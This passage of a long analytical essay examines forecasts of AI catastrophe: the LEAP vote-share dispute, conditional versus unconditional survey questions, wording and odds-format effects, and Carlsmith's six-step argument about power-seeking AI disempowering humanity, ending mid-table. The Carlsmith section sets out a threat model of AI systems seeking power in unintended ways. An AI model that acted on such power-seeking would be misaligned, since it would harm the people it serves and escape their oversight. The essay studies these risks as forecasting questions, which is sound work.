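People don't always obey even this rule. Karger and colleagues asked for forecasts of US economic growth overall and under each of three scenarios, and discarded a respondent's answers if the overall forecast lay outside the range of the other three. For growth up to 2030, this removed 106 of 401 members of the public, about a quarter, even though the check involves no multiplication and economic growth is a more familiar subject than AI catastrophe. It removed only 11 of 159 economists, AI experts and superforecasters,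 but the researchers had first written to those groups about odd-looking answers and invited them to revise.

Narrowing the range for catastrophe also requires the risk under the moderate scenario, which the summary leaves out too, and the probability of each scenario. LEAP's first wave appeared to give those probabilities, with 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress, but critics then pointed out that the 23% was not a probability.

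### The dispute over the 23%

The institute asked panelists to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario as the best match for the world at the end of 2030. The average expert predicted 23% for the rapid progress scenario. In its report, the institute first described this as a 23% chance that the world would most closely resemble that scenario.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) compared this to an election forecast. If a forecaster predicts that a candidate will win 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning might be 70% or 90%, but it certainly isn't 55%. The blogger titotal then worked through the arithmetic in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Panelists in 2030 will have seen what happened, so the vote for "rapid" should be large if progress was rapid and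 small if it was not, while a prediction made in 2025 has to average over both cases.

Two invented panelists show how little the answer reveals:

| | Chance of rapid progress | Expected vote for "rapid" if it happens | Expected vote if it doesn't | Average vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First panelist | 20% | 75% | 10% | 23% |
| Second panelist | 5% | 80% | 20% | 23% |

Both would answer 23%, though one thinks rapid progress four times as likely as the other does. Their best answer also depends on the scoring rule. The institute uses squared error, which rewards predicting the average vote. If it used absolute error, the first panelist's best answer would be 10%, because she thinks there is a four-in-five chance that the vote will be 10%.

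Some respondents may also have misread the question, which came with more than three pages of scenario description. One superforecaster admitted in an online discussion that he had. Some panelists probably gave their own probability of rapid progress, in which case the 23% figure combines answers to different questions.

The institute corrected its wording and now reports that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say that the world is closest to the rapid scenario. Its researchers defended the question, arguing that anyone can count votes, but nobody can score a forecast of "rapid progress" if people in 2030 still disagree about whether it happened. That is a good reason to ask about votes, but an expected vote share is still not the probability of a scenario. titotal suggested asking panelists directly for the chance of each scenario, and adding questions about the vote that the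 institute could score later.

Karger and colleagues used a question close to one of those suggestions. They asked for the probability that each scenario would be the one a panel of experts chose most often. The average AI expert gave 16% for rapid progress, 46% for moderate and 38% for slow. The figure for rapid progress was low even though respondents had been shown an earlier panel's average prediction that "rapid" would get 22.3% of the vote. The respondents were mostly different people answering at a later date, so the wording may not explain the whole drop. But some drop is expected, because a minority of panelists will probably choose "rapid" even if most do not, and those votes raise its expected share above the probability that it gets the most votes.

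For the total risk, the dispute turns out to matter less than the missing moderate scenario. The moderate risk by 2100 should lie somewhere between the 2% for slow progress and the 10% for rapid. Using each end in turn gives:

| Weights for slow, moderate and rapid progress | Total if moderate progress carries a 2% risk | Total if it carries a 10% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 28%, 49%, 23% (predicted votes) | 3.8% | 7.8% |
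| 38%, 46%, 16% (probabilities) | 3.3% | 7.0% |
| 10%, 40%, 50% (invented) | 6.0% | 9.2% |

Replacing the vote shares with probabilities lowers the total by less than one percentage point, while the unknown moderate risk can change it by about four points. These totals come from multiplying group averages by group medians, so they are only a rough guide to what the median expert would have said.

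The last row uses invented weights because the other weights are becoming outdated. In spring 2026, the median expert on the panel expected AI to complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% reliability by the end of the year. During the survey, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Someone who now thinks rapid progress is as likely as not, and accepts the panel's conditional estimates, would put the risk by 2100 at 6% or more.

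The weights and the risks also describe slightly different worlds. Panelists vote for the scenario that matches best, so the vote for "rapid" would include worlds that fall somewhat short of the description and worlds that go well beyond it, while the 10% risk applies to worlds that match the description. Bouchard complained that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress and might lead respondents to expect more than they otherwise would. A report co-author replied that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened.

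### When the condition comes true

Nobody can check LEAP's scenarios until the end of 2030, but an earlier Forecasting Research Institute study of epidemics included a condition that came true within months. Experts in that study estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, first with no assumptions and then under each of thirteen assumptions about what language models could do. The median estimate was 0.3% with no assumptions and 1.5% if, by early 2026, AI matched the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

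The two medians fit together only if the supposition was unlikely. Call its probability p, and the risk if it proved false r:

0.3% = p × 1.5% + (1 − p) × r

The risk r can't be below zero, so p × 1.5% can't exceed 0.3%, and p can't exceed 20%. It could be 20% only if there were no chance of such an epidemic unless AI matched the virologists. If r were a more plausible 0.2%, p would be just under 8%.

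The median answers were consistent with each other, since most participants didn't expect AI to reach this level until after 2030. But the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched the top team in April 2025. AI had probably also met another of the thirteen conditions, strong performance on long written questions about creating biological threats.

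If the experts stood by their conditional answers, their estimate for 2028 should then have risen from 0.3% to about 1.5%, even with no change in their views on biology or AI's effects on it.

The 1.5% may not have been a considered judgement about this particular test. The experts also estimated the risk if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. That condition measures dangerous ability directly and sounds far more alarming than a good exam score, yet the median estimate was lower, at 1.25%. The two medians don't contradict each other, since either condition could be met without the other. Still, respondents may have taken several of the conditions to mean much the same thing, that AI had become very good at biology, and raised their estimates by a similar amount each time.

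A later survey suggests what forecasters thought once the condition had come true. Some months after o3 had matched the virologists, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about a laboratory trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. Before anyone saw the trial's results, the median forecaster put the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%. The earlier experts had given the same figure when they thought the milestone was years away, but had said the risk would be five times as high once AI reached it.

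This is more surprising because the later survey counted any outbreak that caused at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, including some that the earlier survey left out. If anything, its estimate should have been higher.

This comparison is too loose to show that people don't act on their conditional forecasts. The samples were different, and the later one had a larger share of superforecasters. Its forecasts also varied widely, with a quarter at 0.005% or less and a quarter at 1% or more, so the two medians of 0.3% could match by chance. Some respondents may not have known about o3's score. Others may have counted on safeguards, which the earlier study would support. Its experts thought that if AI let half of non-experts make influenza, protections against misuse of the models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders would bring the risk back down to 0.4%.

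The trial's results then gave forecasters a reason to discount test scores. Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, while others also had language models, several with their biosecurity safeguards removed. Only 6.6% of the internet-only group and 5.2% of the group with models completed all three tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The median forecaster had predicted 12% and 27%, respectively.

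Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, now knowing these results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The change was small given how surprising the results were, perhaps because many forecasters had never thought that novices with chatbots were the main danger.

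Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how a different result would change their estimates. If a repeat of the trial with newer models found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median estimate would be 0.7%. If half succeeded, it would be 1.3%. A fivefold increase in laboratory success would therefore roughly double these forecasters' estimate of the risk, whereas a good score on a written test had multiplied the earlier experts' estimate by five. Taken at face value, the weaker evidence had the larger effect. I think practical results should count for more than a written test, so the earlier 1.5% may be too high, the later estimates may be too low, or the two panels may have disagreed.

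A proper test would record people's conditional forecasts in advance. Once the condition had come true, it would ask the same people for an overall forecast and what else had changed their minds since. If another LEAP wave repeats the catastrophe question after 2030, it could run this test on a much larger scale.

### Looking for questions that would change minds

Conditional forecasts can also show which future events are worth watching. The Forecasting Research Institute developed a method called conditional trees to identify them. Interviewers ask an expert which nearer event would most change their estimate of a distant outcome, such as human extinction from AI by 2100. That event becomes a branch point. Forecasters estimate how likely the event is, then how likely the distant outcome would be if the event happened and if it didn't.

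A good question has an uncertain answer and a large effect on the forecast. A forecaster might put a distant outcome at 10%. If an event has a 50% chance of happening, and would move her estimate to 15% if it happened and 5% if it didn't, her estimate will move by five percentage points either way. An event that would raise her estimate to 80% but has only a 1 in 500 chance would move it by less than 0.3 points on average, because the event would nearly always not happen and she would learn almost nothing from that.

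The institute produced 75 questions by interviewing 21 AI experts and three superforecasters. Eight superforecasters then gave the conditional forecasts. Based on those forecasts, the interview questions that would resolve in 2030 were on average nine times as informative about extinction as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. This group of forecasters was small, and their answers measure how much they expected to learn from the questions, which may differ from how much they will learn.

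The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 22 people who disagreed about AI worked together to understand why. The worried group, all experts in the field, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The participants looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and shift their views the most. Based on their own conditional forecasts, the answer to one of the best questions they found would narrow the gap of roughly 20 percentage points by about one point.

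This is less odd than it sounds, because coherent forecasters can't expect news to raise or lower their estimates on average. If they did, they should have changed their estimates already. Suppose a worried forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and gives some warning sign a 25% chance of appearing by 2030. She would go up to 30% if it appeared and down to 16.7% if it didn't, and weighted by their probabilities, these average 20%. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.12% gives the sign only a 5% chance, and would go up to 1% if he saw it.

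He thinks the sign probably won't appear, so he expects her estimate to fall to 17.3% on average, which would narrow the gap by 2.7 points. She expects his estimate to rise to about 0.3% on average, which would narrow it by 0.2 points. If both had given the sign a 25% chance, neither could have expected it to bring them closer, however much it would change their estimates. A question can be expected to narrow a gap only if the two sides already make different predictions about it, and people who disagree about 2100 may agree about most of what will happen by 2030.

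Events outside the list of questions can still change people's minds. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates during the project, and three of them said this was because politicians and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

In a small pilot by METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute, eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would become at least three times as fast before 2029. The median was 20% for the experts and 8% for the superforecasters. When both groups supposed that AI could outdo human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the medians were 20.5% and 18%, so most of the gap had come from different views about whether AI would reach that level. Supposing that AI scored highly on a set of day-long research tasks made little difference,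 since many participants already expected it to do so by 2027.

The groups also estimated the chance of four extreme events, including disasters on the scale of COVID and a doubling or halving of the world's energy use in a single year. The experts' medians were all above 18%, and the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions when they supposed that progress had become three times as fast. This hardly narrowed the gap between them, because doubling an estimate of 0.5% adds only half a percentage point. The gap remained even when they supposed a tenfold acceleration.

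Karger and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked economists and AI experts about growth, employment and inequality. The respondents disagreed mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and much less about how soon it would arrive. For a world with rapid AI progress, the median growth forecast up to 2030 was almost the same among economists who thought such progress relatively likely (3.3% a year) and those who thought it unlikely (3.5%).

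METR's pilot had only 18 participants, and some of their estimates differed by several orders of magnitude, so it can't show how common this is. But the participants' written reasons suggest one source of the remaining gap. The experts generally thought a threefold acceleration meant that somebody had built AGI, which they expected to transform energy use. The superforecasters disagreed about whether it meant AGI, and even those who thought so expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the worst outcomes.

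## Survey wording and assumptions built into the question

The forecasters in METR's pilot imagined different scenarios when they read the same condition, which became clear only because they wrote down their reasons. Researchers surveying thousands of people can't depend on written reasons, but they can randomly assign different wordings and compare the answers. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) did this with the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and 2,778 people (about 15%) replied.

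At the end of the survey, each respondent got one of three questions about extinction. All three asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but the cause or the deadline differed.

| Cause named in the question | Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
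| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

### A narrower event with a higher number

If humanity dies out because people can't control advanced AI, then AI advances have caused its extinction. AI advances could also cause extinction without any loss of control, for example if somebody used a perfectly obedient AI to design a weapon that killed everyone. Someone with consistent beliefs therefore can't give a higher answer to the control question than to the general one. If everyone in a population is consistent in this way, the population's mean and median can't be higher for the control question either, and the same should be true of large, randomly assigned groups. Yet the people asked about control gave a higher mean answer, and their median was twice as high.

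Chance probably doesn't explain the 3.2-percentage-point gap between the two means, since with answers this spread out, sampling noise would typically shift the gap by about 1.2 points. The 2022 round of the survey showed the same pattern, with means of 20.5% for the control version and 15.7% for the version about AI advances in general, and medians of 10% and 5%. Fewer than 170 people answered each version that year, so the 2022 gap, taken alone, could have been due to chance.

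The doubled median exaggerates the effect. People favour round numbers, so a median can stay at 5% while opinion shifts and then jump to 10%. Among those asked about control, 51.4% gave a probability of at least 10%, and the lowest share for any of the three versions was 41.2%. The median can therefore double when one respondent in ten answers differently. The mean, which rose by about a fifth, is a fairer measure.

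Nobody saw both versions, so no individual contradicted themselves. Naming a cause may have brought a story to mind and made the event seem more likely, as in the conjunction fallacy. The grammar may also have misled people, because "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing human extinction" can be read as taking the inability for granted and asking only whether it would cause extinction. Suppose a respondent thinks there is a 40% chance that people will be unable to control advanced AI, and a 25% chance that this inability would lead to extinction. Her answer should be 10% if she reads the question as intended and 25% if she takes the inability as given. The second answer is coherent, but it answers a conditional question that the researchers didn't mean to ask. It is unclear from the survey how many people read it that way.

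The version with a deadline did not cause this problem. Its mean was 1.8 points lower than the general version's, as it should be, though a gap that small could be chance. Taken at face value, the two means imply that almost nine-tenths of the risk falls within the next century.

Katja Grace, who has led every round of the survey, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the group as a whole must put at least 5% on extinction from AI at any time and by any route, because some people put at least 5% on extinction within a century and others put at least 5% on a more specific version of the problem. This follows if respondents are coherent. But the same reasoning, applied to the control question, implies a median of at least 10% for the general risk, and the 1,321 people who were asked about the general risk gave a median of 5%. The variants therefore support a median of at least 5%, but they don't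 show whether it is 5% or 10%.

### Why assuming human-level AI didn't raise the answer

Nearly all respondents also answered a question that assumed "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) would exist at some point, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, ranging from extremely good to extremely bad (for example, human extinction). The median for the extremely bad outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%.

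If AI can cause extinction only once high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists, then being told to assume HLMI can't lower a coherent person's estimate of the extinction risk. Yet the question that assumed HLMI had a much lower mean than the general question, 9% instead of 16.2%, though the medians were the same.

The median did not change because the question set no deadline for HLMI. A respondent who is 95% sure that HLMI will arrive eventually, and puts the unconditional risk at 5%, should raise her answer only to 5.3% when told to assume that it will arrive. The superforecasters whose median rose more than fourfold were asked to assume AGI by 2070, which was far from certain.

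The lower mean is harder to explain, but the five-way split may partly explain it. A respondent with no idea how likely extinction is might write 50% when asked about it alone, but would be unlikely to do so when dividing 100% among five outcomes. If one person in six wrote 50% on the extinction question and 10% in the split, the mean would fall by 6.7 points, close to the actual difference of 7.2, and the median might not change.

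The two questions may also have covered different events. Someone who expects people to end up comfortable but powerless could count that as severe disempowerment in one question and as only "on balance bad" in the other. AI Impacts acknowledges that it isn't clear exactly what respondents considered extremely bad, and some wrote in outcomes other than extinction. Question order could also have mattered, because the extinction question came last, after people had spent perhaps 15 minutes thinking about where AI might lead.

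Supposing that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist can legitimately lower a respondent's answer, because it also means supposing that no earlier, weaker AI wiped out humanity first. But few respondents are likely to have put much weight on that possibility, so it can't explain a drop of nearly half.

With so many differences, the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of assuming a milestone. The individual answers could be more informative. Because the same people answered both questions, an analyst could count how many gave a lower probability with HLMI assumed than without that assumption.

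AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, and Grace wrote in July 2025, in the forum thread *AI researcher surveys with similar results to Katja Grace*, that the results should be out soon. They don't appear to have been published yet, so the 2023 figures are still the latest from this series. Respondents gave them before most of the progress that has since shortened forecasters' timelines.

### The milestone has a wording too

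Turning a conditional estimate into an overall one requires the probability of the milestone, which is even more sensitive to wording than the risk estimate. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents for the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of being feasible, and the other half for its probability by fixed dates. The two formats are logically equivalent, but the 50% point was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second's. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which describes the first round of the survey, reported effects of this kind in all of its questions about timing.

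Changing the definition made a larger difference. Another group of respondents estimated when "full automation of labor" would be possible, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecasts gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and full automation a 50% chance by 2116, even though the two ought to arrive at about the same time, since an occupation is more or less a set of tasks.

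The forecaster from earlier puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% with the milestone and 1% without it. If she uses the researchers' 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, her overall risk is 10.5%. Full automation had a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116, and a straight line between those points gives it about 15% by 2047. With that figure, her overall risk is 3.9%. The total changes even though her view of the danger is the same in both cases and the two definitions describe nearly the same machines.

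Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap of almost 70 years between the forecasts for HLMI and full automation. People asked about full automation had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking of particular jobs may have reminded them of obstacles. Some may have forecast when employers would adopt automation, although the question asked when it would be feasible. And only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", so those who feared a war or a collapse had to allow for it only when forecasting full automation.

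### Assumptions that are easy to lose

An instruction like that one makes a question conditional even if the rest of it looks unconditional. A clearer example is the March 2026 survey at Harvard, which reused the researchers' general question about extinction and disempowerment but added, in brackets: "Assume that companies developing AI technology proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention." Respondents to the original question had to judge for themselves whether governments would step in.

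Greg Kestin and Nate Soares, who ran the survey, acknowledge in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that this clause may have pushed estimates upward. It should have done so for anyone who thinks intervention would help. But it probably explains only part of the gap between the audience's mean of 50.5% and the researchers' 16.2%. For the clause to explain the whole gap, an audience member who gave the mean answer would have to think unimpeded development at most 32% likely and see no danger if somebody did intervene. If they instead thought it 70% likely and put the risk at 20% otherwise, they would answer 41% without the assumption, and the clause would account for about nine points of the 34-point gap.

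Who answered probably mattered more, because the audience had come to hear Soares talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Of the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, eight were faculty or academic researchers and thirteen were retired. Ten rated their familiarity with the arguments about AI risk as expert level.

The audience chose from seven probability bands with verbal labels such as "roughly a coin flip". Only one band lay below 5%, and the analysis counted everyone who chose it as 2.5%, whether they meant 4% or one in a million.

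These effects can be compared with how much the same audience's answers changed when the wording stayed the same. After about an hour of talk, discussion and questions, its mean had risen to 56.9%. That six-point increase is nearly twice the gap between the researchers' answers about control and about AI advances in general. Some of it may have come from social pressure, since people answered just after a speaker had argued for a high number.

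People can easily leave out a built-in assumption when they quote a result. The abstract of the Harvard paper mentions "unimpeded AI development" in one sentence and reports in the next that the median estimate of existential risk from advanced AI was 70% after the event. Quoting only the second sentence turns a conditional estimate into an unconditional one.

Assumptions about safety work can matter as much as assumptions about regulation. Clarke and colleagues, whose survey had researchers divide the risk among five scenarios, also asked for the total probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI, and the median answer was 10% and the mean 23%. They then asked respondents to imagine that AI safety and governance would receive no more money or work from people aligned with effective altruism, longtermism or rationality, movements with a strong interest in AI risk. The median rose to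 25% and the mean to 32%.

Respondents were told that this imagined world had no other important differences from the real one. They could therefore estimate the causal effect of the work without wondering what sort of world would have lost it. The Harvard question gave no such guidance, so some people may have pictured today's politics without the regulators, while others may have pictured a world so unworried about AI that nobody had wanted to regulate it.

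### A broader question with a lower answer

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sent a survey to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them wanted or intended. Forty-four people replied, and their estimates had a median of 30% and a mean of 40%.

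Clarke and colleagues surveyed a similar population at about the same time. Their definition of an existential catastrophe due to AI was broader, since it covered misuse and bad governance as well as systems that don't do what people intend. Their 75 respondents gave a lower median probability, 10%, even though a broader event should get a higher one.

Differences in who answered the two surveys explain part of this gap. In Bensinger's survey, five of the 27 people who named an employer worked at MIRI, and those five gave a mean answer of 80%. In the survey by Clarke and colleagues, only one of the 43 who named an employer worked there. Leaving out MIRI's staff and everyone who named no employer cuts Bensinger's mean to 28%, not far above the other survey's 23%. The median barely falls, from 30% to 26%, so MIRI can't be the whole explanation. Bensinger also invited staff from OpenAI and DeepMind,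 whereas Clarke and colleagues invited people from a longer list of smaller groups. Bensinger's respondents knew who was asking, and some would have known that he thought the risk was high.

The answer scales differed too. Bensinger let people write any number, while Clarke and colleagues offered a list that started at 0.0001% and had fourteen options below 10% but only two above 90%. As Bensinger pointed out, such a list suggests that low answers are normal. It also lets people report a very small risk, which the Harvard bands did not.

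The two surveys' questions may have sounded different to respondents even where they were meant to ask the same thing. "Drastically less than it could have been" was meant to describe an existential catastrophe, but it is easier to imagine a future that falls well short of its potential than one that deserves the word "catastrophe". One of Bensinger's respondents gave 50% but added that the answer would be more like 15% on a narrow reading, a larger difference than the one between the two surveys' medians. The respondent also noted that the wording could even cover futures in which nobody ever builds sufficiently advanced AI.

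These two surveys can't show that mentioning misuse or listing small percentages lowers estimates, because they differed in sample, scale and wording, and few people answered either one.

### Percentages and odds

The largest format effect on record in this field was found in surveys of the general public. The organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5%, with 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up with the same sample, participants first saw ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then gave their estimates by filling in the X in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

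The first of these changes is a factor of 750,000. The event was the same, so this is a framing effect, and it is far larger than the differences between AI experts and superforecasters. The odds format, the examples or both might have caused it. The examples gave people other unlikely events to compare extinction with, and the median ended up close to the odds given for a newborn becoming president.

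The odds format itself may also make a risk feel larger. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis*, a 2023 guide to presenting numbers, explains that people generally see less risk in a percentage such as 5% than in a frequency such as 1 in 20. Someone who wants to express "possible but very unlikely" would then need a smaller probability in odds than in percentages. However, the guide describes how people perceive numbers they are given, and nothing suggests that perception alone could account for a factor of 750,000.

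The relative size of the two risks hardly changed. When people answered in percentages, the median for AI was two-fifths of the median for extinction from any cause, and when they answered in odds, it was half. The public seems to have had a fairly steady view of AI's share of the danger but almost no fixed view of its overall size.

Nobody seems to have repeated this test on AI experts or superforecasters. Grace and colleagues accept that a similar effect might apply to AI researchers to some extent, though they think quantitative training might reduce it. Superforecasters in the tournament gave tiny numbers even when answering in percentages rather than odds. Their highest estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times their lowest, excluding answers of zero.

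AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt that AI researchers' 5% stands for a minuscule probability. Someone who thinks the risk is 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would put 0% or 1%. Many respondents gave 10% or more, and it would be odd if they meant their answers seriously but those who answered around 5% did not. Researchers who had thought a lot about the social effects of very advanced AI should have come across other examples of rare events, but their median for extinction was 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it.

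The argument about whole numbers is effective against simple rounding as an explanation, but weaker against the possibility that respondents have no particular number in mind and pick 5% because it looks small on a scale that runs to 100. The comparison with people who had thought more is hard to interpret because people who worry about AI also think about it more. Even if experts are far less impressionable than the public, the effect could still matter. A tenfold drop would be tiny compared with the public's, but it would lower the researchers' median from 5% to 0.5%.

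The odds answers may not be better, because examples about lightning and presidents can lower answers just as a scale of whole percentages can raise them. A fairer test would show one group examples of rare events and another group examples of common ones, such as rolling a five, then have some people in each group answer in odds and the rest in percentages.

### No direct test of the conditional question

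No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to a conditional or an unconditional question about AI catastrophe. The 2023 survey of AI researchers came close, with a large sample and random wordings, but everyone received the question that assumed HLMI. The Forecasting Research Institute uses its scenarios to "partially identify" how much risk rapid AI progress adds. This doesn't show whether supposing rapid progress distorts people's answers. Zhao and colleagues did give different questions to separate groups, but their experiment was about Mars landings and merging space agencies, not AI.

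To test for a framing effect directly, researchers could ask one group for the overall chance of catastrophe. They could ask a second group for the chance of reaching the milestone, the risk if it is reached and the risk if it is not, then calculate the overall risk implied by each person's answers. Both numbers would describe the same event, so a clear gap between the group means would be a framing effect. If answers varied as much as the AI researchers' did, about 920 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of three percentage points. The 2023 survey had enough respondents for three groups of that size.

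## One panel, three routes to a number

In May 2023, superforecasters working with Good Judgment, a forecasting company, answered three kinds of question about roughly the same danger: that people would lose control of AI and suffer an existential catastrophe. Multiplying their median answers for six successive steps gives a chance of about 0.2%. When asked directly about the whole event, they gave a median of 1%. Their forecasts of the chance that AGI arrives, and of the chance of a catastrophe if it does, imply at least 2.4%.

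### Carlsmith's six steps

The six steps come from the 2021 report by Carlsmith, who was then a research analyst at Open Philanthropy. He wanted to set out the case for worrying about AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended. Each step is a premise about what happens by 2070, and he estimated its probability assuming all the earlier premises were true.

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build "APS" systems (65%). The letters stand for advanced, planning and strategically aware. Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. It makes plans and carries them out, using a fairly accurate model of what gaining power over people would achieve.
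2. There are strong incentives to build these systems (80%). Carlsmith's main doubt was that collections of specialised programs might do the same work.
3. Safe APS systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use (40%). "Safe" means only that the system wouldn't seek power in unintended ways in the situations it would actually meet.
4. Some of the systems that people deploy do seek power in unintended ways, and together they cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
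5. This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered (40%).
6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product is 5.1%, which Carlsmith reports as about 5%.

The probability of the fourth step depends heavily on the steps before it. A trillion dollars of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and Carlsmith expected smaller failures to come first as warnings. But if steps 2 and 3 hold, companies badly want these systems and unsafe ones are easier to make, which he thought raised the probability a lot. He put it at 65% given the earlier steps, but his numbers imply only a 13.5% chance of reaching the trillion-dollar failure by this path. If he had forgotten the conditions and entered 13.5% at step 4, his total would have been 1.1%.

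Carlsmith asked readers not to put too much weight on his numbers. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. In May 2022 he added a note raising the total to more than 10%, but gave no new figures for the individual steps. Answers of 75%, 92%, 46%, 75%, 46% and 95% would be enough to double the total, though none is more than 12 percentage points above his original answer.

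### Catastrophes outside the six steps

The 5% is a lower bound even for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI before 2070, because the six premises don't cover every case. Carlsmith gives examples. Somebody might build an unsafe APS system out of scientific curiosity, with no strong incentive, or release one by accident. A system too limited to count as APS might also seek power. He guessed that cases like these would add a percentage point or two.

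He was less definite in the discussion under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the forum post where he first shared the report. He wrote there that he didn't see such cases making up more than, for example, half of the risk. If they made up half, the total would be about 10%. Adding only a percentage point or two to the 5% would put their share nearer a fifth. He expected most of them to involve a failure of step 2 or step 3, since almost any catastrophe of this type would have to pass through the last three steps.

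The report also leaves out catastrophes in which AI isn't seeking power, such as one where it helps the wrong people to take over. Eli Lifland, who reviewed the report for Open Philanthropy, gave 30% for Carlsmith's scenario and 35–40% for any existential catastrophe involving AI. A survey answer about "AI catastrophe" may cover these other catastrophes too, so it isn't directly comparable with Carlsmith's 5%.

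### Fewer steps, and safer-sounding ones

Rob Bensinger objected in the same discussion that a 5% chance of catastrophe means being about 95% confident that there won't be one, which seemed to him "an awful lot of confidence". He suspected that splitting the event into six steps had lowered the number. Carlsmith had added an appendix as a first attempt to address that worry. It restates the argument with three premises instead of six, then rewrites both versions in terms of things going well.

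In the three-premise version, the chance that APS systems become feasible is still 65%. The chance that safe ones are much harder to build is 35%, and the chance that unsafe ones then cause an existential catastrophe by disempowering humanity is 20%. The product is 4.6%, which Carlsmith again rounds to 5%.

The second number is 35% rather than the original 40% because this version no longer assumes strong incentives. Without those incentives, he thought, an unsafe system would be less likely to look attractive. The law of total probability recovers the figure he must have had in mind for that case:

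35% = 0.80 × 40% + 0.20 × 15%

So his answers imply that if nobody has a strong incentive to build APS systems, there is a 15% chance that safe systems are much harder to build.

The two versions are very slightly inconsistent. Removing a requirement can't make an event less likely, so the three-premise total should be at least 5.1%, but it is 4.6%. Raising the last answer from 20% to 23% would fix this. The error is far smaller than the uncertainty Carlsmith describes, and it probably comes from his use of round numbers.

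The positive versions ask for the chance of being safe at each step. With three premises, the answers are 35%, 65% and 80%. Multiplying these would be a mistake, because humanity avoids this catastrophe if the chain breaks anywhere. The right calculation adds the separate exits:

35% + (0.65 × 65%) + (0.65 × 0.35 × 80%) = 95.5%

Each positive answer is 100% minus its negative counterpart. The same is true of the six-premise version, where the answers are 35%, 20%, 60%, 35%, 60% and 5%. Carlsmith deliberately made his numbers consistent. He admitted that the exercise probably did little to remove framing effects, because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. A real test would involve showing the positive version to people who hadn't seen the negative one.

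The positive version does make it easier to see where his confidence came from. Of the 95% chance of avoiding the catastrophe, 35 points come from futures where APS systems aren't feasible by 2070. Another 31 come from futures where people want such systems and safe ones aren't much harder to build. Only about 15 points depend on people avoiding or containing the failures once unsafe systems are easier to build.

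### What the superforecasters answered

Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract for Good Judgment to have superforecasters review the report, make their own predictions for its premises, and forecast AGI and its dangers. Twenty-one of them answered the questions about the premises in September 2022, each working alone. Good Judgment classed ten as AI experts and the rest as non-experts. It then posted the questions on a platform where forecasters could challenge each other and revise their answers, and other superforecasters joined in. After a last round of revisions in May 2023, Good Judgment took the median of the latest forecasts for each question.

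| Step | Carlsmith, 2021 | Running product | Superforecasters, May 2023 | Running product |
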